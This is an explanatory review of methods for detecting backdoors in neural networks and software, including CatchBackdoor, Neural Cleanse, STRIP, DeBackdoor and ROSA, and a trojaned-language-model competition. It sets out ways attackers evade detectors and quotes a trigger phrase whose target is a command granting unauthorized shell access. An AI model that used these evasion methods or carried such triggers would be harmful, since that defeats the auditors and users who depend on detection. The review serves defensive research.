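Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on any picture, and that most labels have no backdoor. Wang and colleagues examined several ways to violate these assumptions.

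A large trigger can give its label a mask of ordinary size, which lets the backdoor escape detection. In the example above, a mask of 82 instead of 24 would have scored 1.96 and been missed. On traffic signs, the test began to fail when the planted square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit depends on how hard the other labels are to reach, and was 18% of the picture for digits and 39% for the face model with 1,283 people. The test can still catch a large trigger, because a small part of it may be enough to activate the backdoor. That may be why *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that Neural Cleanse caught all 20 models of one design whose trigger was a faint image blended into the picture.

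Input-aware backdoors cause a more basic problem because they use a different trigger pattern for each picture, and the search looks for a single pattern that works on every picture. Xu and colleagues trained 60 models with such backdoors, in three network designs, and Neural Cleanse found none of them.

If a trigger works on only one source class, the examiner can search for a trigger separately for each pair of source and target labels. Wang and colleagues did this successfully on digits, where there are 90 pairs. With 1,283 labels there are more than 1.6 million pairs, and at 14.6 seconds each the search would take about nine months on one graphics processor. They suggested a faster divide-and-conquer search but left testing it to later work.

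In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger changes every label to a different one, such as each digit to the next digit up. The trigger sends no more pictures to one label than to another, so the search for a single target has no shortcut to find. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, with eight kinds of trigger. Neural Cleanse was right 55.0% of the time when backdoors had a single target and 23.1% when they were all-to-all. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so on this collection the test did worse than guessing against all-to-all backdoors.

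An attacker can also plant a separate trigger for each of many labels. The search may still find every trigger, but the outlier rule stops working. If five labels in the example had masks between 22 and 26 and the other five had masks between 88 and 110, the median would lie between the two groups and no backdoored label would score above 1. In the experiments, the rule became unreliable on traffic signs once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious examiner look at the recovered patterns as well as their scores.

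The method also depends on useful gradients. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as slow and inaccurate on spiking networks, whose neurons send on-or-off pulses over time. The pulses produce gradients that do little to guide the search, and the time dimension makes the search space much larger.

### Stimulating single neurons

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), short for artificial brain stimulation, looks for the side effects of a backdoor inside the network. The examiner runs a clean picture through the model, varies one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records the score for every label. A neuron is suspicious if increasing its activation strongly favours the same label whatever the picture shows.

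The examiner then picks the ten most suspicious neurons and searches for a trigger for each, according to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022). Guo and colleagues say the search favours a small pattern that strongly activates the chosen neuron and changes the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. To check the recovered pattern, the examiner adds it to clean pictures. In the version that *BELT* (2023) describes, the model counts as backdoored if a pattern succeeds on more than 88% of those pictures.

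ABS needs only one clean picture per label, and according to a review by Gao and colleagues, it does not depend on the trigger's size. Liu and colleagues reported detection rates above 90% in most of their tests. But the method assumes a single neuron can activate the backdoor. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a simple way to evade ABS, using a trigger that works only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. This backdoor needs several neurons at once, and ABS missed it. On the newer collection by Mirzaei and colleagues, ABS was right 63.1% of the time for backdoors with one target and 30.4% of the time for all-to-all backdoors.

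### Blending inputs

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks inputs to a running model using only its output probabilities, because the person checking may have no access to its neurons. A strong trigger should keep working when another picture is laid over it, whereas a clean picture should become hard to recognise. In the paper's example, a backdoored model gave varying answers for a clean 8 blended with other digits. When the 8 carried the trigger, the model classified every blend as a 7, the attacker's target.

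For each incoming picture, the system makes N copies and blends each with a different clean picture. It then measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, using entropy. If the model gives label i the probability pᵢ, the entropy for one blend is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the picture's score is the average, H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain, and about 3.3 when it divides its confidence evenly among ten labels. The system flags a picture if its score is too low.

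The formula measures how uncertain the model is about each answer, not directly whether the answers agree. If a model scattered its answers over all ten labels but was completely certain each time, H would still be 0. The method works because blending clean pictures usually makes a model less certain.

The user sets the threshold using only clean pictures. On photographs of everyday objects, clean pictures scored 0.97 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 would wrongly reject about 1% of them. No triggered picture scored above 0.00000001. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the system missed 1.85% of triggered pictures in one of five experiments and none in the other four. It also detected a trigger made of a faint cartoon image covering the whole picture. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took about 1.3 times as long as an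 ordinary classification.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on almost any picture and surviving blending. A trigger that works only on one source class may stop working once the picture underneath it changes, and Gao and colleagues excluded such triggers from the threats they aimed to stop. STRIP also missed the backdoor in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), which the attacker hides in the network's design. The entropy of 20 pictures was nearly the same with and without the trigger, and STRIP flagged none of them.

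### Grouping the training examples

Developers who still have the training data can search it for poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) argues that poisoned and ordinary examples with the same label should produce different activations, because the model reaches that label for different reasons. The model labels an ordinary picture of a speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but it gives a poisoned picture the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the trigger.

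The developer trains a model on all the data, including any poison, and records each example's activations in the last hidden layer. After compressing these activations to fewer dimensions, the developer divides the examples of each label into two groups with a standard clustering method, k-means. The method always produces two groups, even for clean data, so the developer still has to decide whether one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues offer several tests:

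- **Size.** Clean examples tend to split about evenly, so a much smaller group is suspicious.
- **Separation.** A silhouette score measures how clearly the two groups separate. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 if no trusted data are available.
- **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model without the suspect group and uses it to label that group. If most examples get a different label from the one in the data, they are probably poisoned.

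Suppose the retraining test is applied to a suspect group of 500 pictures labelled "speed limit". A new model labels 460 of them "stop sign" and 20 "speed limit". The ratio 20/460 is about 0.04, far below the recommended threshold of 1, so the developer would remove the group.

In experiments with digits, traffic signs and film reviews, clustering almost always separated poisoned from clean examples. The method needs no trusted data, which was unusual at the time, but it assumes that the two kinds of example separate clearly. Newer attacks are designed to blur the difference. The Adap-Blend attack, which Xu and colleagues include in their tests, cuts the trigger image into 16 pieces and uses a random half of them in each poisoned training picture. The attacker uses the complete trigger only after deployment.

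Activation clustering can also fail to detect natural trojans, which are trigger-like patterns that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that the method could not distinguish sets of clean pictures from sets that also contained such patterns, and that many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the others.

### Using adversarial tools to find backdoors

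Shan and colleagues found that gradient attacks succeed about equally often on clean and backdoored models, so the success rate alone is little help in detecting a backdoor. But the tools researchers developed for adversarial examples can measure more than the success rate.

*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies four detectors of adversarial examples to triggered inputs. An adversarial example usually lies just across the boundary between two labels, because the attacker makes the change as small as possible. A triggered input tends to lie much further from the boundary, because the same trigger has to work on every picture.

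This difference matters most for model mutation, which adds random noise to the classifier's weights and checks whether an input's label changes. A little noise changes the labels of adversarial examples but few others. With much more noise, most clean pictures change labels, while triggered pictures keep theirs. To detect triggered inputs, Jin and colleagues therefore had to increase the noise and flag inputs whose labels stayed the same. The other three methods use activations. One checks whether the apparent label changes abruptly between layers. Kernel density estimation and local intrinsic dimensionality compare an input with clean examples of its predicted class.

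The table gives each method's AUC for triggered inputs, with the AUC for adversarial examples in brackets.

| Method | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, square trigger | Faces, watermark trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | 0.93 (0.98) | 0.82 (0.94) | 0.97 (0.92) | 0.81 (0.85) |
| Label changes between layers | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.96 (0.85) | 0.95 (0.95) | 0.96 (0.95) |
| Kernel density | 1.00 (0.85) | 0.99 (0.80) | 1.00 (0.81) | 0.71 (0.78) |
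| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.97 (0.93) | 0.99 (0.91) | 0.88 (0.83) | 0.76 (0.85) |

Several methods worked better on triggered inputs than on the adversarial examples they were designed to detect. The watermark trigger, which covered the whole picture, was harder for most methods. Two other methods, which slightly blur or otherwise alter the input to undo an attack, failed because the triggers survived. All the backdoors used fixed, BadNets-style patterns, so the scores do not cover input-specific triggers. The activation-based methods respond similarly to adversarial and triggered inputs, so an alarm from them does not show whether anyone planted a trigger.

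Fares and Nandakumar (2024), in *Attack To Defend*, judged whole models instead, without access to their weights. The examiner trains a reference model on a small clean dataset, creates adversarial examples that fool it almost every time, and shows the same pictures to the suspect model. The suspect's sensitivity is the share of its accuracy that it loses:

sensitivity = (accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy on adversarial pictures) / accuracy on clean pictures

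A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 30% has a sensitivity of 0.68. Fares and Nandakumar found that a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 worked well on all their datasets. They also found that in backdoored models, the neurons most affected by an adversarial change overlapped more with those most affected by the trigger than they did in clean models. This suggests that adversarial attacks partly exploit the backdoor.

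The result is compatible with that of Shan and colleagues, who attacked each model using its own gradients. When almost every attack works, success rates can differ little between models. Images made to fool another model succeed less often, so a difference can be visible.

Across seven kinds of backdoor and three datasets, this test was right between 86.6% and 100% of the time. Some older detectors did poorly in the same experiments, despite strong earlier results. In 2020, the litmus-pattern detector had an AUC close to 1 on digits and everyday objects and 0.96 on traffic signs. Against the 2024 selection of attacks, its accuracy never exceeded 82.5%, and it was 50% or lower in 7 of 18 comparisons. Neural Cleanse still reached 93% accuracy on traffic signs with small visible triggers. On photographs of everyday objects, it scored 50% against two subtler attacks because it classified every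 model as clean. One of these attacks leaves the training labels correct, and the other adds a different invisible trigger to each picture.

Fares and Nandakumar also tried to evade their own test by training a backdoored model to resist adversarial examples. The trigger then worked much less often, and they concluded that resisting adversarial examples conflicts with keeping the trigger effective. The attack by Liu, Khalil and colleagues is a reason for caution. Its trigger switches off the model's resistance, so the model might pass a sensitivity test that uses only pictures without the trigger.

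Mirzaei and colleagues designed a detector, TRODO, that should also work on adversarially trained models. It uses pictures unlike the model's training data, such as heavily distorted photographs. A classifier with k labels should have a confidence of about 1/k in its answer to such a picture. The examiner uses PGD to raise that confidence and measures the average increase. Mirzaei and colleagues expect a larger increase in backdoored models because these have "blind spots", regions where the model easily becomes confident about an unfamiliar picture.

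The examiner uses the smallest size of change that raises a clean reference model's average confidence to 0.5. With ten labels, that average would start at about 0.1. The suspect model would look compromised if changes of the same size raised its average confidence to 0.8. For two simple types of network, Mirzaei and colleagues proved that sensitivity to adversarial changes grows at least in proportion to the trigger's size and the share of poisoned examples. By the same reasoning, a small trigger planted with few examples should leave a weaker signal.

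TRODO's detection accuracy was 90.7% for backdoors with one target and 87.5% for all-to-all backdoors. Without clean training data, it was about 79% for both. On adversarially trained models with a single target, TRODO's accuracy was 87.3%. The accuracy of MM-BD, the best older method on normally trained models, fell from 79.3% on those models to 62.1% on adversarially trained ones. When an adaptive attacker trained the model to hide the increase in confidence, TRODO's accuracy on all-to-all backdoors fell to 75.9%.

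BAN, a detector by Xu and colleagues, changes the model instead of the picture. The examiner multiplies the weights of each neuron by a number close to 1, choosing the numbers to cause as many errors as possible on clean pictures. The errors spread over many labels in a clean model but tend to collect at the attacker's target in a backdoored one, because the changed weights partly activate the backdoor. The examiner then looks for features that the model does not need for correct answers and checks whether they lead to one label.

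Xu and colleagues tested BAN on photographs of everyday objects, using three network designs and five attacks as well as clean models. BAN was right 97.2% of the time on average, against 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, but results varied widely between attacks. On one network design, Neural Cleanse caught all 20 models with a BadNets trigger, while two newer detectors, FeatureRE and Unicorn, caught 14 and 18. Xu and colleagues explain that newer methods often look for the strong internal features that sophisticated attacks produce, and can miss the weaker features of a simple patch. A newer detector can therefore miss backdoors that an older one would catch.

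### TrojAI and the choice between weights and triggers

In most of these studies, researchers tested detectors on models they had trained themselves. TrojAI, a US programme that built thousands of clean and backdoored models, provided a common test. IARPA announced it in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. NIST ran a public leaderboard. The programme concentrated on finished models rather than on finding poisoned examples.

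In their final report, Reese and colleagues compare two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. Trigger inversion, the method Neural Cleanse uses, works back from the model to find an input pattern that activates the suspected backdoor. Weight analysis is fast and worked best on small models when the examiner had reference models for comparison. Its performance fell sharply on large, complex networks because the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant among so many parameters.

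Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion to be more powerful and "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew, but it requires a lot of computation. They also found that a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another, so teams had to do substantial new work when they moved from images to language.

Mirzaei and colleagues ran several published detectors on TrojAI's image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of models each detector judged correctly. K-Arm is a faster form of trigger inversion that concentrates on the most promising labels. MM-BD searches for a label whose score can exceed all others by an unusually large margin.

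| Detector | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75.1 | 72.2 | no score | no score | no score | no score |
| ABS | 70.3 | 66.8 | 62.0 | 70.8 | 76.3 | no score |
| K-Arm | 91.3 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 | no score |
| MM-BD | 68.8 | 73.2 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 51.3 |
| TRODO | 86.2 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 61.3 |

None of the five methods in the table uses weight analysis, so the table doesn't show which of the two strategies is better. The time needed for inversion can vary widely. Neural Cleanse took just under ten minutes per model in round 0 but more than six hours in round 2, while K-Arm went from about four minutes to 29. K-Arm scored higher than the newer TRODO in three of the five rounds for which both have scores, but TRODO needed only about two to three minutes per model. TRODO's accuracy was about 90%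 on the models that Mirzaei and colleagues had trained themselves, but only 61.3% in round 11.

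## What does backdoor testing add to detection?

A detector can classify a model correctly without producing an input that triggers the backdoor. Weight analysis, for instance, never runs the model. Backdoor testing produces many such inputs, which developers can examine and use to retrain the model.

The term "backdoor testing" comes from the first version of the CatchBackdoor paper, which Jin and colleagues posted in December 2021. They defined it as generating examples that are diverse, quick to produce and high in coverage, and used "detection" to mean finding a backdoor without regard to those qualities. In 2024 they published the paper at ECCV, a computer vision conference, with "testing" replaced by "detection" in the title, and they called the same method a detector.

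The distinction between testing and detection is therefore not settled, even among the people who drew it. Other researchers also mix the two terms. *BDMMT* (2023) uses model mutation to detect triggered inputs, but calls the method "testing". *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives language models twenty everyday prompts, such as "Tell me a joke", and deliberately includes nothing close to a trigger. This is a kind of test, but it doesn't try to guess the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) groups random input generation and trigger inversion under the name dynamic probing.

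The words "testing" and "detection" still imply different standards. A detector is good if its verdicts are right, but a set of tests can give the right verdict and still be poor if the tests are all nearly the same.

### How CatchBackdoor generates its tests

CatchBackdoor borrows from fuzzing, a technique in which software testers run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for failures. It starts from ordinary pictures, called seeds. Jin and colleagues had noticed that in a backdoored model, clean pictures with different labels relied on different neurons, while triggered pictures all relied on much the same ones. As they added more of the trigger to a picture, the important neurons shifted gradually towards that shared set. A search might therefore be able to follow the shift without knowing the trigger. It works like this:

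1. For a seed x with correct label y, compute each neuron's contribution, ∂L(x, y)/∂φₙ(x), where φₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. The contribution shows how strongly a small change in that activation would change the loss.
2. In each layer, take the three neurons with the largest contributions and link them from layer to layer. This is the seed's benign path. It leaves out the fully connected layers near the output, so that the paths of different seeds stay varied.
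3. Change the input so that the contributions along the path grow, then work out the path again. Repeat this for about 30 rounds and save every path.
4. Count how often each neuron appears in the saved paths. The most frequent neurons in each layer, now including the fully connected layers, form what Jin and colleagues call the critical trojan path.
5. Compute the gradient t of that path with respect to the pixels and add it to the seed at half strength, x′ = x + 0.5 · t, keeping every pixel between 0 and 255. The pattern t serves as the recovered trigger.
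6. Do this for many seeds, run the generated inputs through the model and count the labels.

The count in step 6 gives the label change rate:

label change rate = (generated inputs that get the most common label) / (all generated inputs)

If the rate is above 50%, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model is probably backdoored and that the most common label is the attacker's target.

Suppose a tester generates 100 inputs from ten pictures of each of ten animals. The model labels 83 of them "cat", a rate of 83%, so the tester reports a backdoor that leads to "cat". At most ten of those 83 inputs came from pictures of cats, so the label changed to "cat" for at least 73 of the 90 others. With a clean model, the same procedure should produce more varied labels. If the most common label had a rate of 21%, the tester would not report a backdoor.

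Jin and colleagues followed one seed, a handwritten 0, in a model whose backdoor makes it answer 9. By the eighth round, the most important neuron in the fifth layer had changed, but the model still read the digit as 0. After 30 rounds, the most important neuron in every layer was the same as for a picture with the real trigger, and the model answered 9.

The method depends on different seeds ending up on the same path. To check this on digit models, Jin and colleagues measured the overlap between the path each search had reached and the path that real triggers use. They divided the number of neurons on both paths by the number on at least one, so two sets of eight neurons that share six have an overlap of 0.6. The overlap rose to about 0.6 by the 35th round and stayed there, whether the search had started from a digit, a picture from another dataset or random noise, so a tester who has no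 suitable pictures can start from noise. In 12 combinations of model and attack, searches from noise gave an average rate of about 73%.

### What the experiments found

Jin and colleagues checked the 50% threshold on 50 clean and 50 backdoored classifiers, trained on three image datasets. Clean models stayed below 50% and most backdoored ones were well above it. They report a separate AUC for each threshold between 40% and 60%, usually above 0.9. An AUC normally covers all thresholds at once, so each value here is probably the average of the share of clean models and the share of backdoored models that the test judged correctly. If so, the test usually misjudged fewer than 10 of the 100 models.

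They then compared CatchBackdoor with other methods, generating 500 inputs for each backdoored model. The table shows label change rates from the 2024 version for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It was trained on small photographs of everyday objects. Blending attacks mix features of one class into pictures of another. Attacks marked "adaptive" train the model to hide the differences that detectors usually look for. "Missed" means the inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

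| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 81.6% | 90.4% | 93.6% |
| Poison Frogs (blending) | missed | 75.0% | 87.0% |
| Hidden Trigger (blending) | missed | missed | 70.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope (blending) | missed | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Sleeper Agent (blending) | missed | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding (adaptive) | missed | missed | 83.0% |
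| Deep Feature Space Trojan (adaptive) | missed | missed | 61.4% |

CatchBackdoor caught all seven attacks, including three that both older methods missed. Its lead over newer methods was much smaller. The 2024 version added a comparison with Unicorn, a trigger inversion method from 2023, which reached 79.8% and 63.2% on the two adaptive attacks. K-Arm did better than CatchBackdoor on some attacks that leave the training labels correct. Jin and colleagues suspect that the neurons CatchBackdoor tracks are less closely tied to the target label in those cases.

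The comparison also favours CatchBackdoor by scoring every method on the label change rate. Neural Cleanse's verdict depends on how small the recovered pattern is, not on that rate. Its 81.6% label change rate therefore gives little indication of whether it would have flagged the model when used as Wang and colleagues intended. The table covers only backdoored models, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

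Jin and colleagues also designed two attacks to evade CatchBackdoor. One trains the model to even out the contributions of important neurons, and the other makes neurons contribute to the answer on triggered pictures much as they do on clean ones. The label change rate stayed above 85% against both. On VGG16, a larger image classifier from 2014, the generated inputs had a label change rate of 85.1% against the first attack, about the same as the real trigger's 84.6% success rate. But that attack evened out only five neurons in a single layer, and the testers had raised the number of neurons they tracked per layer from three to five, so a more determined attacker might evade the test more successfully.

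CatchBackdoor's reported running time fell between the 2021 and 2024 versions of the paper. The 2021 version gives 6,620 seconds on a VGG network, compared with 780 for ABS. The 2024 version gives 940 seconds to generate 100 inputs on VGG19, compared with 864 for ABS and 1,907 for Neural Cleanse. All these models had about ten labels. Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every label and CatchBackdoor doesn't, so the gap between them should be wider on a model with hundreds of labels.

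The first version of CatchBackdoor missed three models trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The 2024 version missed an attack called Marksman on the same dataset. A Marksman attacker can make the model assign an input any label they choose. Jin and colleagues think this creates several paths, so there is no single path for the search to find.

Finally, they tested 100 age classifiers and 100 gender classifiers from the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection. Two age models and one gender model looked suspicious, and Neural Cleanse and ABS flagged the same three. Nobody knows whether anyone tampered with these models, and Jin and colleagues say the cause may be a natural trojan.

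The gender result is especially hard to interpret because those models have only two labels. One label always gets at least half of the inputs, so a 50% threshold would flag practically every gender model, clean or not. Jin and colleagues singled out only one, so they presumably relied on how far it stood out from the others.

### How varied are the tests?

By the 2021 definition, backdoor tests should be diverse and have high coverage. CatchBackdoor starts from diverse seeds, but it works only if they converge on one path and most of the generated inputs then get the same label. A more successful search therefore produces tests that affect the network in more similar ways. Diverse seeds are useful evidence that the shortcut works on many pictures, but they don't show that the tester has tried many kinds of trigger.

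The rule can miss a model with several backdoors because Jin and colleagues assume one trigger and one target label. Suppose an attacker plants three triggers that lead to three different labels, and a tester generates 300 inputs, 100 for each trigger. All 300 inputs set off a backdoor, but only 100 change to any one label, so the label change rate is 33% and the rule classifies the model as clean. The tester would notice the backdoors only by looking at the individual inputs or grouping them by label.

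All-to-all backdoors cause a similar problem because the trigger sends each class to a different label. Jin and colleagues report rates as high as 89.2% for these backdoors on AlexNet. If every input followed the attacker's rule, a single rate over inputs from all ten classes could not be that high, so they must have calculated it separately for each class or target. A tester who doesn't suspect an all-to-all backdoor would not know to do that.

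Jin and colleagues varied the size of the trigger. On digit images, CatchBackdoor still flagged a model whose trigger covered 22 by 22 of the 28 by 28 pixels, about 62% of the picture, though only with a rate of 56.2%. Neural Cleanse began to fail at 10 by 10 pixels and K-Arm at 13 by 13. The method therefore works across a range of sizes, but they don't estimate how much of the space of possible triggers the tests reach. Such an estimate would be hard to make, because neuron coverage barely distinguished triggered from clean inputs in their measurements, and nobody can list every patch, filter and warp that an attacker might use.

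Most of the tested models are also small and old by current standards. The smallest digit classifier has 7,206 parameters and the largest photograph classifier has about 140 million. Rates were similar, between 76% and 92%, on two newer image models that are both transformers (the design behind most language models). Rates tended to be lower on deeper networks. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the many redundant neurons in deep networks, which make the important ones stand out less.

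### Repairing a model with the generated inputs

A developer who knows only that a model is backdoored can reject it or look for another. With inputs that trigger the backdoor, the developer can also try to remove it by giving each input the label of the picture it was made from and training the model further on these inputs. This teaches the model to ignore whatever the inputs have in common. Inputs made from random noise can't be used this way because they have no correct label.

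Jin and colleagues tried this on models with BadNets backdoors. They generated 2,000 inputs with each of several methods, mixed them with other training examples in equal parts, and trained each model for another 20 passes through the data. They measured how often the real trigger still worked on 500 pictures. This rate fell in every case, and it fell more with CatchBackdoor's inputs than with the other methods' inputs. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of CatchBackdoor's inputs.

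That is the best evidence in the paper that generating many tests is useful in itself. However, the paper tries only one kind of backdoor, which uses small patches that nearly every method can find. Wang and colleagues had already repaired models using only one recovered pattern per model, so a repair doesn't always need a large and varied set.

*BadLLM-TG* (2026) does the same for text. A language model trained by reinforcement learning writes candidate triggers for a suspect text model, and the defender retrains the suspect model on them. Attack success fell by 76.2% on average. A language model can write fluent phrases, which a search over individual tokens would rarely produce.

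### Fuzzing for backdoors in ordinary software

Backdoors in ordinary programs are older than those in neural networks, and testers know more about how to look for them. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses fuzzing to find them. One example is a version of sudo, a program that lets a user run commands as someone else, in which a programmer has hidden a master password, "let_me_in".

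A fuzzer needs to produce the password and then detect that something is wrong. Modern fuzzers are good at the first part. They measure coverage, meaning which branches of the code each input reaches, and keep any input that reaches a new one. They also split long comparisons into single bytes, so that each correct byte opens a new branch. A hidden four-byte value such as 0xdeadbeef has 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities, but a fuzzer that can check one byte at a time needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. Coverage works much better for programs than for neural networks because a partly correct trigger may have no visible effect on a network.

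Noticing the backdoor is harder, since a well-written one doesn't crash the program. ROSA, a tool built by Kokkonis and colleagues, first fuzzes the program for about a minute to collect examples of normal behaviour. It then fuzzes for hours and compares each new input with the collected example that took the most similar route through the code. The program should make the same types of system call for both inputs. System calls are requests to the operating system, such as to read a file or start a program. If the types differ, ROSA reports the pair. For example, a wrong password should lead to an error message, so one that starts a command stands out.

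Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were real, from routers and server software, and a researcher outside the project had planted most of the others. ROSA found all 17, in an hour and a half on average. It succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs. An expert then had to check an average of seven suspicious inputs per backdoor, at about two minutes each. For the file server ProFTPD, the suspicious input contained the odd command "HELP ACIDBITCHEZ" and opened a command line with full control of the machine, so the expert could easily recognize the backdoor.

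In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never generated an input that set off the backdoor. Whenever it did generate one, ROSA recognised it. Kokkonis and colleagues knew this because they had copied the programs and modified the copies to print a message when the backdoor fires. ROSA missed one router backdoor in all ten runs with standard starting inputs, but found it in seven of ten runs that started from inputs aimed at web addresses, where a programmer might well hide a secret value.

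Studies of neural networks rarely separate a failure to trigger a backdoor from a failure to recognize one that was triggered. When CatchBackdoor gives a low label change rate for a backdoored model, the generated inputs may have missed the backdoor, which calls for a better search. Or the inputs may have set off several backdoors with different targets and made the 50% rule fail, which calls for a better rule. Researchers who plant their own backdoors could often tell which happened by checking whether the generated inputs activate the same neurons as the real trigger. Jin and colleagues did a version of this check on four backdoored models, and in each, more than half of the ten most important neurons matched.

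A classifier also has nothing like a system call. It only returns a label, with or without a trigger, and "cat" is an ordinary answer. The label change rate makes up for this by combining many answers, but for the same reason it can raise an alarm over an ordinary weakness.

Fuzzing has limits even for programs. Kokkonis and colleagues left out the backdoor that an attacker inserted into the compression software xz, because its trigger needs a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and no fuzzer could guess it in a reasonable time. For neural networks, Childress and colleagues warn that exhaustive fuzzing soon requires too much computation when a trigger has several parts that must appear together.

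### Searching for triggers without access to the weights

CatchBackdoor needs the model's gradients, whereas *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) looks for triggers in models that a developer can run but not inspect, using a small set of clean pictures. The developer first writes down the kinds of trigger to look for, such as a patch of limited size, a faint pattern over the whole picture or a slight warping. Each kind is a template with adjustable settings, which for a patch are its position, shape, size and pixel values.

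The search then tries to maximise the attack success rate within each template. The rate itself is a poor guide, because a small improvement in a trigger usually doesn't change any labels. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version. For each picture, let δ be the model's probability for the target label minus its highest probability for any other label. The smoothed rate is the average over the pictures of

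1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where λ controls how closely the result follows the true rate. Take λ = 10 and a trigger that leaves the target label 0.4 behind the leading one. The picture counts for 0.02. If a change to the trigger narrows the gap to 0.2, the picture counts for 0.12. The true success rate would be zero in both cases, and the search would have no sign of progress.

The method, simulated annealing, starts from a random trigger and changes it slightly at each step, for example by moving the patch or altering a pixel. It keeps every improvement. It also accepts some changes that make the trigger worse, many early on and fewer later, which helps it escape from triggers that are better than their neighbours but still poor. With 10,000 steps and 32 pictures, the search took about a minute or less per label on one graphics processor.

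Popovic and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 models from a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, and did better than all 39 entries. The AUC was 1.0 for faint-pattern triggers on every dataset, and for patch triggers on every dataset except handwritten digits, where it was 0.9. The search also found backdoors whose trigger differs from picture to picture. In those models, a fixed pattern often worked as a trigger too, as a by-product of the attack.

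A developer testing a single model can misjudge it even when the detection method has a perfect AUC. Popovic and colleagues describe a smoothed success rate above 95% as the standard threshold for calling a model backdoored. For one attack that uses faint, picture-specific noise, backdoored traffic-sign models averaged 93.4% in the single-target version and 59.3% in the all-to-all version. Clean models averaged 10.2%, so the two groups are easy to tell apart side by side. But a developer who applied the 95% threshold to just one of these backdoored models would often pass it as clean.

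One advantage of templates over CatchBackdoor's search is that the developer knows what the tests covered. If the search tries every patch position and size up to some limit and finds nothing, the result at least applies to patches of that kind. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which can miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a description of it.

The weaker result on digits came from the clean models. Some of the planted patches were as large as 10 by 10 pixels, so the search had to allow patches of that size, which are big enough to redraw a digit in a 28-by-28 picture. With such patches, the success rate on clean models also approached 100%. The triggers found in clean models were in the middle of the picture, on top of the digit. When the search identified the wrong target label for a backdoored model, that label was always 8. Other digits are easy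 to turn into an 8 by adding a few strokes. On the other datasets too, the triggers found in clean models tended to lead to one particular class.

Popovic and colleagues count any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, "deliberate or accidental". That definition suits a developer deciding whether a traffic-sign reader is safe to install. Finding such a trigger would not justify accusing the supplier of tampering, since an honest supplier's digit reader can fail the same test.

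## If a search finds an input that causes the bad behaviour, was it planted?

Often it was not, and the input may look nothing like the trigger an attacker chose, as with some of the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered from image classifiers. The organisers of a 2023 competition measured this difference in language models by planting triggers and comparing them with the inputs that entrants found.

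### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The challenge took place at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the organisers wanted people who look for trojans to work with people who do red teaming, so they gave each group its own track.

For the trojan detection track, the organisers fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, an openly available language model, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each version to produce 100 harmful texts, called targets, each in response to ten different triggers, which made 1,000 pairs. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" and the target is a Linux command that would give command-line access to accounts that should not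 have it. If a program ran the model's output automatically, entering this harmless-looking phrase could compromise the machine.

Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of the original and altered models. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets, using at most two days of computing on one high-end graphics processor.

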